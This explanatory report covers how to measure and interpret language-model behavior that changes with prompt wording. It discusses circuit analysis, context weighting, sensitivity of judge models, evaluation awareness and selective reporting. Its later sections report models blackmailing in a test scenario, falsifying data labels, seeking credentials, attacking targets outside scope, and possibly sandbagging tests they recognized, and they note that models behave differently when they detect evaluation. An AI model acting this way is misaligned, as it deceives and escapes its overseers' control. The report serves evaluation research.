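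Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, make the same argument about language models. They warn that without a description of regularities in the output, people who study a model's components will struggle to tell what needs explaining from what is noise. They suggest choosing the description B that minimizes

|C(B)| + α · H(M | B)

where |C(B)| is the length of the description in bits, H(M | B) is the uncertainty that remains about the model's output once we know what B predicts, and α sets how much that uncertainty counts.

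We can apply this to the expense example by looking only at whether each reply recommends reporting. If we know only the overall rate of 55%, the uncertainty is 0.993 bits per reply. Knowing the style lowers it to 0.802, and knowing the exact wording lowers it to 0.798. Over 400 replies, knowing the style saves about 76 bits, and knowing the exact wording saves only 1.4 more, which is probably fewer than it takes to write down two extra rates. Unless α is extreme, "80% if formal, 30% if casual" scores better on the criterion than either a single average or a separate rate for each prompt. We can't use the criterion to determine whether formality is what separates the two pairs of prompts.

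### Variation that turned out to have a cause

Neuroscientists have often averaged over trials to remove variation they took to be noise. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) looked for the causes of that variation in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*. They trained mice to lick a spout to report whether a sound or light came from the left or right. They imaged activity across the cortex while cameras and sensors recorded the animals' movements.

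A linear model that included everything the team recorded predicted 41% of the variance in neural activity. Movements that the task did not require, such as whisking, predicted 38% by themselves, while task variables, such as the stimulus and the choice, predicted 18%. Both sets of variables predicted some of the same variance because the mice moved at particular points in the task. When the team scrambled the unrequired movements, the full model predicted 18 percentage points less of the variance, compared with 3 points less when they scrambled the task variables.

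Averaging over trials would not have removed the whole effect, since some of the movements happened at the same point in every trial. Neurons with similar averages also reflected very different combinations of movement and task. *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* reports a related result from more than 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. Activity that looked random reliably encoded a state partly related to what the mouse was doing, and visual input added to this signal without interrupting it. But *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* found signals about previous trials that posture and movement could not fully explain.

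An animal's internal state can also change how much a circuit matters. In 2022, Bolkan, Stone and colleagues used light to inhibit two pathways in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, while mice ran through virtual mazes. Inhibition had no detectable effect when the mice only had to run down a corridor. When they had to count cues on both sides and turn toward the side with more, inhibiting one pathway biased their choices by 42 percentage points, compared with 6 points in control mice.

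The effect varied even within the counting task. A statistical model sorted the trials into states. The pathways had large effects in one state where the mice relied on the cues, but smaller effects in a state where they tended to repeat earlier choices. An average over the whole session would underestimate the pathways' role in the first state and overestimate it in the second. A circuit analysis that pools prompts has the same problem if the model responds to them in different ways.

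Some variation comes from a calculation that uses the wrong weights. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) give the example of a politician with a steady approval rating of 60% and two weekly polls, one of 900 people and one of 100. Weighting the polls by size gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while a simple average of the same two polls raises it to 2.6. In their simulations, adding neurons averages out independent noise but does not correct bad weights. They argue, without a direct experimental test, that bad weights cause most of the variability in complex behavior.

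For the dispute about prompts, this means that variation can be an error and still have a regular cause. Laubrock's base models, for example, adjusted too little when the prompt changed how common AI-written texts were. Someone who considers slang's effect on the expense answer a mistake could still want a circuit that explains why the model gives slang so much weight.

A mouse's movements and internal state may change between two showings of the same stimulus, but a model's replies to an identical prompt differ only because of random sampling. The animal findings are therefore a reason to look for hidden causes of differences between prompts, but not of differences between repeated replies to one prompt.

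### How internal evidence can correct a description

Some neuroscientists doubt that research should start with behavior. Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, argues that terms such as "memory" come from folk psychology and may not match how the brain is divided. If so, a careful study of behavior could give circuit researchers the wrong categories to look for. *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, a response to Buzsáki, opposes giving the brain's physical machinery priority in explaining the mind.

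Krakauer and colleagues think that findings about circuits should in turn lead researchers to revise their account of the algorithm. Franco and colleagues' finding about name order is an example from language models, because a researcher who looked only at GPT-2 small's accuracy would have had little reason to separate the two orders.

Something similar could happen with the expense claim. One of the casual wordings ends with "report him or nah?", which offers the model a negative answer that the formal wording doesn't. If patching showed that much of the gap depended on attention heads that copy "nah" into the reply, the researcher could no longer describe the gap as an effect of informality. They could then confirm this without looking inside the model, by removing "or nah" and collecting new replies.

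Internal evidence can also suggest a description that nobody has tested. Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers inferred that these neurons let the monkey understand the other's intention, but Krakauer and colleagues object that no independent behavioral experiment had shown that the monkey understood anything. Similarly, calling a component that responds to slang and lowers the probability of "report" a "friend persona" would be justified only if the component also predicted how the model answers other questions.

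Froemke (2026) points out in *But What Behavior?* that Krakauer and colleagues take their main examples from areas with a good theory of the behavior, but most behaviors have none. Without such a theory, the conclusion can depend on the choice of test. Voles that lacked a receptor for the hormone oxytocin at first seemed to form normal preferences for a partner, but the same researchers found a clear deficit when they tested the voles after a shorter time together. In the comparison Froemke shows, the voles preferred their partner after five days of living together but not after six hours.

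A test of a language model can hide a mechanism in the same way. If the model recommends reporting 99% of the time, removing a relevant component may not change any answers in the sample. A less clear-cut case, or a metric based on probabilities, might reveal the component's role.

### What each view recommends

Someone who treats wording effects as error should look for a behavior that stays the same when the prompt is reworded. The reporting rates in the expense example all change, but the model may still recognize the padded claim as dishonest in all four wordings and change only its advice. A circuit for recognizing dishonesty would be more likely to work on new prompts than a circuit for the advice, but it would leave out the step that determines whether the model advises the user to report.

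On the persona view, a circuit analysis should explain how the model infers from the context which character to write as. In the mixture formula, this inference gives the weight p(c | x), the probability that the model writes as character c given context x. The researcher would look for components that respond to a prompt's style and affect the answers to many different questions. Persona vectors may describe what these components add to the activations, but the vectors alone don't explain how the model derives them from the text.

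One way to test a candidate component is to patch its activation from the formal version of an unrelated dilemma into the casual expense prompt. If the component helps select a general way of responding, the probability of "report" should rise. If only the activation from the formal expense prompt raises it, the component probably carries something specific to that question.

### Three targets for the expense claim

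Patching requires a number that the researcher can get from a single run. They could ask for a one-word answer, take the probability p that the model says "report", and calculate the log-odds

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rate of 80% gives L = 1.39, and a rate of 30% gives L = −0.85. Asking for one word also changes the context, so the researcher should first check that the gap between styles is still there. Suppose the rates stay the same.

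| Target | Contrasting prompts | Metric | What a successful circuit would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tendency to say "report" | Padded and honest claims, in all four wordings | L averaged over the wordings | How the model turns padding into a recommendation across both styles |
| Answer within the formal framing | Padded and honest claims, formal wordings only | L on formal prompts | How the model gets from padding to "report" when the question sounds official |
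| Difference between framings | Formal and casual wordings, padded claim in both | Share of the 2.23 gap in L that a patch restores | Where the model picks up the style and how that changes its answer |

A researcher who chooses to explain the model's average tendency should report faithfulness for each style, because an average can make a bad circuit look perfect. Suppose that L is −3 for an honest claim in either style, which is about a 5% chance of "report". The full model's average L for the padded claims is 0.27. A circuit that ignored style and gave 0.27 in every wording, or a 57% chance of "report", would have a faithfulness of exactly 1 if the researcher averaged L before calculating faithfulness. Calculated separately, its faithfulness would be 0.75 on the formal prompts and 1.52 on the casual ones.

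**The answer within one framing** is the easiest target to interpret, and it may be all a company needs if its chatbot only gets formal questions. Describing the result as "how the model decides whether to report a colleague" would be too broad, because a comparison within one framing can't reveal which parts of the model respond to formality.

**The difference between framings** is the natural target for the persona view, but its contrast is the hardest to control. The two wordings quoted at the start of this report differ in length, grammar and point of view as well as formality, and one includes "nah". Patching will find components that respond to any of these differences. The researcher could write pairs that differ in one feature at a time, such as a formal question in the first person and the same question in the third person. They should also include honest claims in both styles. If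 formality raises L by the same amount when nobody has done anything wrong, the model may just be more likely to output "report" in formal text.

The choice of metric can make a component's effect seem to differ between styles even when the mechanism is the same. Suppose a component adds 1 to the log-odds of a behavior on both formal and casual prompts. Strengthening it enough to add another 1 would raise the rate of the behavior from 80% to 92% on formal prompts and from 30% to 54% on casual ones. The increase is twice as large on casual prompts in percentage points, but the same in log-odds. Users experience the change in probability, while log-odds are often closer to how a network adds up evidence, so researchers should choose between the two metrics before seeing the results.

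### Can anyone interpret the circuit of an unstable behavior?

One objection to studying context-dependent behavior is that if the model answers in several ways for several reasons, the circuit will combine all of them, and nobody will be able to say what it does. Conmy and colleagues recommend choosing a well-defined behavior for this reason, and the mixture of addition and entity binding that Rai and colleagues tested shows that the risk is real.

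But a behavior can vary between contexts and still be well defined. Unlike the 55% average, the 50-point gap doesn't depend on the mix of styles, so it is the more stable target if it passes the four behavioral tests for a situation profile. When Bolkan and colleagues separated the states, their results also became easier to interpret.

A repeatable difference in behavior doesn't guarantee a simple circuit. Krakauer and colleagues describe experiments in which people learn to correct for a disturbance to their movements. Several kinds of learning contribute to the improvement at once, even though it looks like a single process of learning from errors. The difference between a model's responses to formal and casual prompts could likewise be very repeatable and still come from dozens of small effects.

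A narrower task may not help either. *Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition* (Musall, Urai and colleagues, 2019) points out that a simple task limits how varied neural activity can be, so researchers may not learn how the same neurons work under more complex conditions. In a language model, a circuit found with one rigid template may be easy to interpret partly because the template gives the model little to respond to.

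### Attribution graphs and single prompts

Some researchers avoid averaging by explaining one prompt at a time. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers that approximates those layers' outputs using features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, the graph shows how active features influence one another and the model's next token. Because the replacement is approximate, researchers have to check important steps by intervening on the original model.

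An attribution graph for a casually worded prompt about expenses might show a path from slang through features for friendship to a lower probability of "report". That path would help explain the model's answer to that prompt, but we can't tell from the graph alone whether it also appears in other casual prompts or would disappear in a formal one. Many of the graph's features may just represent money or workplaces, and appear in both casual and formal prompts.

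If the model writes three sentences before giving its advice, the researcher also has to decide which token to explain. An early phrase such as "I get why you're torn" may already have determined the recommendation, in which case a graph for the word "report" would mostly trace the recommendation back to that phrase.

Comparing enough graphs to generalize takes a lot of work. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, estimates that interpreting the graph for a single prompt can take an experienced person about two hours. At that rate, 12 workplace dilemmas in two styles would take 48 hours. Birardi's automated method selects influential features from one graph, tests them on related prompts in varied contexts, and groups those that respond similarly. This could help separate features for slang from features for expense claims, but Birardi tried it on only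 five prompts.

Some evidence suggests that explanations of single prompts can generalize. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes an Anthropic result in which the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Franco and colleagues used a different tracing method and also found that circuits for individual prompts fell into groups. Researchers may therefore be able to study a few prompts from each group in detail, as long as they test the resulting explanation on prompts they did not use to form it. A few graphs chosen for being easy to read would not be enough.

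### When to postpone a circuit analysis

A circuit analysis will nearly always return some set of components, even if the behavior is poorly defined. It is probably too early to run one when

- sampling variation could explain the effect, or it has not yet carried over to new items
- a different readout removes the effect, or the one-word format needed for patching does
- the contrasting prompts differ in several ways and nobody has tested those differences separately
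- the researcher can't name a result that would count against their description of the behavior.

These conditions apply to claims about how a model produces a behavior, and they shouldn't prevent exploration. Froemke notes that rare events can be the most informative, and that researchers may have to push animals to their limits in artificial settings before a useful theory is possible. For the same reason, a single attribution graph for a strange reply can be a good source of hypotheses.

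The expense example isn't ready for circuit analysis, because the gap comes from four prompts about one dilemma, and the formal and casual versions differ in more than style. The researcher should write several new dilemmas, vary formality and point of view separately, and remove "or nah". This would take perhaps a day. If the gap disappeared, there would be no formality effect for a circuit analysis to explain.

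## Interpreting an evaluation whose result changes with the prompt

Researchers can postpone a circuit analysis of the expense claim until they have better prompts, but a company about to launch a chatbot needs a figure now. It could get two different reports from the same 400 replies. An analyst who treats the wordings as exchangeable would say that the model recommends reporting 55% of the time on average, but that the average over other wordings could be almost anything from 9% up. If the analyst instead treats style as a condition of interest, the report would give separate rates of 80% for formal questions and 30% for casual ones, each give or take about 6 points.

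The reports are consistent with each other. Each row of the table is also an average, taken over two wordings. The decision the reader has to make determines how many rows a report needs and whether it also needs a single number.

### Comparing two models

Averaging over trivial changes to a prompt makes a comparison between models fairer, because such changes often affect some models more than others. When Romanou and colleagues padded questions with quotation marks and newlines, the rankings of six models before and after the change had a correlation of only 0.63 to 0.67.

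Averaging over formal and casual questions is riskier. Suppose a second model recommends reporting in 60% of replies to formal questions and 45% of replies to casual ones. If both kinds of question are weighted equally, the first model recommends reporting slightly more often (55% against 52.5%). If 90% of questions are casual, the second model recommends it more often (46.5% against 35%). The order changes once more than 57% of questions are casual, so the ranking depends on a weight the evaluator may never have considered.

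A model that seems robust on one test may not be robust on another. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared questions that have right answers with questions about beliefs, and found that robustness depended jointly on the model, the dataset, the type of question and the kind of prompt change.

Giving every model the same prompt can also be the wrong comparison. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2025) points out that companies usually tune the prompt for the model they use, and reports that tuning the prompt separately for each model greatly changed the final ranking. A company that plans to tune its system prompt should compare models using the prompt tuned for each, on questions not used for tuning. If a company's users will write their own prompts, it has more reason to average over untuned prompts.

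### Predicting behavior in use

To predict how often a behavior will occur in use, an evaluator needs the rate in each context and the share of use that each context accounts for. If context k has rate pₖ and share wₖ, the expected rate is

Σ wₖpₖ

If 90% of the people who ask about expense claims write casually, the weighted average is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35%, not the unweighted 55%.

The main uncertainty in the 35% estimate may come from the weights. Sampling variation gives the estimate a standard error of about 3 points. But if the company knows only that casual questions make up between 80% and 95% of use, the expected rate could be anywhere from 32.5% to 40%, even if both measured rates are exact. The estimate also ignores any style the researcher did not test, such as questions from people writing in a second language.

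The weights also affect how the evaluator should divide a fixed number of replies between casual and formal wordings. Assigning 360 of the 400 replies to the casual wordings would lower the standard error of the expected rate from 2.9 to 2.3 points but raise that of the formal rate from 2.8 to 6.3 points. This would be a bad choice for anyone who needs to know what formal users will see.

Records of real use can supply the weights directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn and had both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol write a new ending. A monitor then rated any misaligned behavior for severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and Sol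 73 times (0.135%) at level 3 or above.

Common tasks appear more often than rare ones in such a sample, so nobody has to guess how much weight to give each task. But the weights reflect the tasks of OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI cautions that the result does not directly measure safety for outside users. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, even though its total was lower.

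Other figures in the same document would be a poor basis for predicting behavior in use. OpenAI built its "Production Benchmarks" from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The benchmarks can still help show whether a new model handles known problems better than the old one.

### Averages and worst cases

An average can be exactly right about how often something happens and still mislead someone who has to manage the risk. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in 50 contexts that are equally common in use. One model misbehaves in 2% of replies in every context. Another misbehaves in every reply in one context and never in the other 49. The averages are equal:

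(50 × 2%) / 50 = (100% + 49 × 0%) / 50 = 2%

The table assumes that users are spread evenly over the contexts, that each user sends 50 messages in a single context, and that replies are independent.

| | 2% in every context | 100% in one context, 0% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 2% | 2% |
| Users who see the behavior at least once | 64% | 2% |
| Bad replies to the worst-affected users | About 1 in 50 | All 50 |
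| Chance that a test of 10 random contexts, with 100 replies in each, finds nothing | Practically zero | 80% |

The 2% figure doesn't show which model is worse or which is easier to fix. If the behavior is a mildly rude remark, the first model may be worse because it annoys more people. But if the behavior is giving usable instructions for a weapon, the second model is much more dangerous, because anyone who finds the bad context can get the instructions every time. The second model may also be easier to fix, since the developer can block that one context or retrain the model on it.

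The last row matters most when choosing tests. Both tests use 1,000 replies, which is plenty for measuring a 2% rate that is the same everywhere. For the second model, the evaluator needs more contexts, because more replies in the same ten would not help.

Choosing the right contexts to test is difficult because it's often hard to guess where a model will do badly. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues in which even strong models did much worse on some wordings of a prompt than on others, and the worst wordings were often unpredictable. A good average score doesn't help a patient whose question is worded in a way the model handles badly.

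Some evaluators search for failures instead of sampling contexts. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker can try repeatedly to get unsafe help from the model, and the model succeeds only if it gives none in any of the allowed attempts. A model with an independent 2% chance of failing each attempt would succeed 98% of the time if the attacker were allowed one attempt and 36% of the time if it were allowed 50.

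Worst-case figures tend to be too high. Suppose the true rate of bad replies is 2% in all 50 contexts and the evaluator collects 20 replies in each. The worst context will usually have two bad replies, or 10%, and in about three tests out of ten it will have at least three, or 15%. The evaluator should rerun the worst context and report only the new rate.

Measuring a rare behavior also requires many runs in each context. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test with 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing the behavior. In 20,000 further runs, the prompts described the harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra produced no false labels. Pooling the two conditions would give a rate of 0.06%, compared with 0.17% in the first condition and zero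 in the second.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a larger difference in a simulated hacking exercise. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was in bounds, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. An organization that writes careful instructions can reasonably expect a rate closer to the second, but it can't assume the rate is zero.

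### Whether the model or the judge changed

The discussion so far has assumed that the measured rates are accurate. When a judge model scores the replies, its instructions are also a prompt, and rewording them can change the score even if the tested model's replies stay the same. Hua and colleagues traced much apparent prompt sensitivity to rigid scoring, and found that using a judge model reduced this apparent sensitivity. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that this does not show how much prompt sensitivity the judge itself adds.

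Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested the two kinds of prompt separately. They checked models' step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about pictures for missing steps, contradictions and invented details. In one test, they varied the prompt GPT-5.2 received for writing its explanations. The judge found an error in 23% of explanations with the original prompt, 26% with a paraphrase, and 19% with a prompt that told the model to use only what it could see or had read. With 50 scenarios per prompt, each rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so sampling variation could explain these differences.

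The other test kept the explanations fixed and varied only the judge's instructions. The researchers had deliberately put errors into these explanations, and people had checked them, so the right answers were known. A generic prompt asked whether there was a factual or logical error. A second prompt defined the three types of error, and a third also told the judge to look for missing steps. The judge caught 31% of the missing steps with the first prompt, 79% with the second, and 90% with the third. But with the third prompt, it also reported errors in half of the sound explanations, up from 20% with the other two.

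As Park and colleagues put it, a change in the first test is about the model's reasoning, while a change in the second is about the measuring instrument. To see how much the instrument matters, let q be the share of explanations with a missing step, s the share of these that the judge catches, and a the share of sound explanations that it wrongly flags. The judge will flag

f = qs + (1 − q)a

Suppose 30% of a set of explanations have a missing step and the rest are sound.

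| Judge's instructions | Missing steps caught (s) | Sound explanations flagged (a) | Share flagged in total (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 20% | 23% |
| With definitions | 79% | 20% | 38% |
| With definitions and a reminder to look for missing steps | 90% | 50% | 62% |

The model's behavior is the same in all three rows. An evaluator who knows s and a can recover the true rate by solving for q:

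q = (f − a) / (s − a)

All three rows then give 30%, apart from rounding, but they are not equally useful. A 1-point error in f becomes an error of about 9 points in q with the generic instructions, compared with 1.7 points when the judge has definitions.

The same correction casts doubt on the results of the first test. The judge in that test flagged 19–26% of GPT-5.2's explanations, using the instructions with definitions. With those instructions, it had wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. If its false-alarm rate was the same in the first test, few of GPT-5.2's explanations may have contained any error, whereas Park and colleagues conclude that about one in five did. The rate could be different for GPT-5.2, because it was measured on another model's explanations, but the raw percentages alone can't support Park and colleagues' conclusion.

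The wording of a judge's instructions can substantially change the results of a safety test. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected replies from six models to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same replies under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or the judge's assigned role shifted the share of replies judged harmful by as much as 20.1 percentage points.

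The instability is less alarming when broken down by subject. For copyright requests, a quarter of the benchmark, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the instructions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. So most of the instability probably comes from an unclear definition of copyright harm, and clarifying that definition might reduce it more than averaging over judges would.

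DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate and MiniMax M2 the lowest under all 12 sets of instructions, but the order of the models in between often changed. Zhang recommends publishing the judge's exact instructions and possibly the range of results, and acknowledges that the disagreement doesn't show which instructions are right. Determining that requires human labels, which Park and colleagues had.

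A judge that gives the same verdict every time may still be very sensitive to its instructions. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the temperature moved one judge's agreement score by at most 0.6 points, while changing the format of its prompt moved agreement by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and model. The format effect had a different size for another pairing, and the opposite direction on hard questions. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) also found little variation when four models regenerated their answers, but switching to a second judge reversed the ranking of two of them.

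A researcher can isolate the judge's effect by keeping the replies fixed and changing only the judge's instructions, so that any difference must come from the judging. Isolating the model's effect is harder because changing its prompt may alter the style of the replies as well as their substance, and the judge may respond to the style. Zhang cites a finding by Eiras and colleagues that small changes in output style could raise the share of harmful replies that a safety judge misses by up to 24 points. For the expense claim, people who can't see the question could label a sample of replies from each style. If the judge makes more mistakes on casual replies, the researcher can apply the correction separately to each row before calculating the gap.

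### When a model recognizes a test

Many safety evaluations put a model in an invented situation, and the model may recognize it as invented. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Signs of a test are part of the context, and the model's behavior may depend on them. This matters for interpreting a score, whether or not the model is aware of anything in the sense that a person is.

Signs that a scenario is a test are a serious problem for averaging results across prompts. If an evaluator rewords a scenario a hundred times and every version looks like a test, the average will describe how the model behaves in tests.

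In 2025, Anthropic reported a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which models acting as office assistants had an opportunity to blackmail someone. According to *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated.

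Blackmail was more than eight times as common when the model called the scenario real, but believing in the scenario may not have caused the difference. Anthropic grouped the runs by what the model wrote, not at random, and whatever led it to write "this is a test" may also have led it to behave well. Suppose that half of all runs begin with careful reasoning and half with careless reasoning. In careful runs, the model calls the scenario a test 90% of the time and resorts to blackmail 5% of the time. In careless runs, those figures are 10% and 55%. Blackmail would then occur in 50% of the runs where the model calls the scenario real and 10% of those where it calls it a test, even if the statement had no effect on what the model did next.

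Experiments that change the model's internal state give better evidence of a causal effect. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic found features in the model that respond to fake or suspicious content, then suppressed them. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognizing tests explained only part of its improvement. Suppressing a feature can have side effects, but this comparison, unlike the Opus 4 one, does not depend on the model sorting its own runs.

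Anthropic doubts that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to deceive anyone, and suggests that recognizing a test may make ethical principles more salient to it. A persona theorist would probably agree, since a context full of ethical traps is evidence about what kind of assistant fits the text. But an innocent explanation doesn't change how far the evaluation result is from the model's behavior in use.

Anthropic did not publish full results from its blackmail scenarios and similar tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often identified them as tests. The company explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that it did not trust the results to represent behavior in real situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

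A model may also represent a situation as a test without mentioning it. In April 2026, Anthropic looked for this in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and, according to a summary titled *Evaluation Awareness*, found signs of it in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. The signs appeared only in the activations in 6.5% of turns and only in the text in 0.8%. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. An evaluator who searched only the text would therefore have missed most cases. For a 2026 study of misbehavior in simulated deployments, Anthropic chose its main cases from transcripts in which the model did not mention an evaluation, but cautioned that this fell far short of ruling out subtler recognition.

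The Codex simulation provides a rare comparison with real use. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this difference might have been misleading if Astra behaved better because it recognized the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Recognition that the models stated in their reasoning therefore doesn't explain the difference. Unstated recognition could still explain some of it, and the excluded tasks may have differed in other ways.

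Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In UK AISI's hacking exercise, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of danger. But UK AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before acting outside their instructions. A model that misbehaves when it thinks its environment is simulated may therefore be dangerous if it mistakes a real environment for a simulation. UK AISI had not yet established how much this reasoning affected Astra's actions.

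Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suspects that the newer model recognized some biology tests and held back on them. A lack of progress in biology would also explain its weak scores, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

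An evaluator should report how often a model seems to recognize the test, and how it behaves when it does and when it doesn't. Weighting these two groups by how common they are in real use would give almost no weight to the runs where the model seems to recognize a test. This weighting is valid only if recognition caused the difference in behavior, or if the other runs were otherwise typical of real use. We don't know whether either is true for the Opus 4 comparison.

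### Selective reporting

Reporting results by context makes mistakes and abuse easier. Even if context makes no difference, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A researcher who wants a dramatic finding can report only the context that produced the false alarm, and a company that wants a good score can report only its best one.

Reporting a single score doesn't prevent a company from choosing the prompt that gave the highest one. Suppose a company tries ten equivalent prompts whose scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will be about 3 points above the average by luck alone. After OpenAI raised some of Astra's published scores, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts wondered about "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. This was only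 a suspicion, but outsiders had little information with which to check it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI had not even given the number of questions in one internal test of made-up facts.

A weighted average is just as easy to manipulate if the evaluator chooses the weights after seeing the results. Publishing the separate rates alongside the mean is useful because readers can then apply their own weights.

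Evaluators can reduce these risks by following three rules:

- Before collecting replies, write down the contexts, their weights, the scoring rule and the one or two comparisons that matter most. Label anything else as exploratory.
- Keep some prompts out of training, prompt tuning and the search for interesting patterns, and use them only for the final check.
- Publish the mean and the full breakdown, including contexts with no effect, with the number of prompts and replies behind each figure.

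*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) follows the second rule in a study of how to remove bad behavior through training. Its main test uses eight prompts with 100 replies each. A second test uses 48 prompts that earlier researchers had registered in advance, with 25 replies each, and none of these prompts appears in the training data or the main test. The second test has 50% more replies, but if the prompts are exchangeable, the error from the choice of prompts has one-sixth the variance.

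Measuring a rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 replies, so a breakdown by 50 contexts would need about 5,000. An evaluator who can collect only 400 should choose fewer contexts or combine similar ones in advance. With eight replies for each of 50 contexts, the differences between contexts would mostly be sampling variation, and readers would inevitably notice the most extreme rates.

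For the expense claim, the researcher could register two styles, a dozen workplace dilemmas (four of them held out), and the company's best estimate of how its users write. The published result would give the rate for each style, the weighted rate, and the gap on the held-out dilemmas. If the company later learns that only 60% of its users write casually, it can recalculate the weighted rate without collecting new replies.
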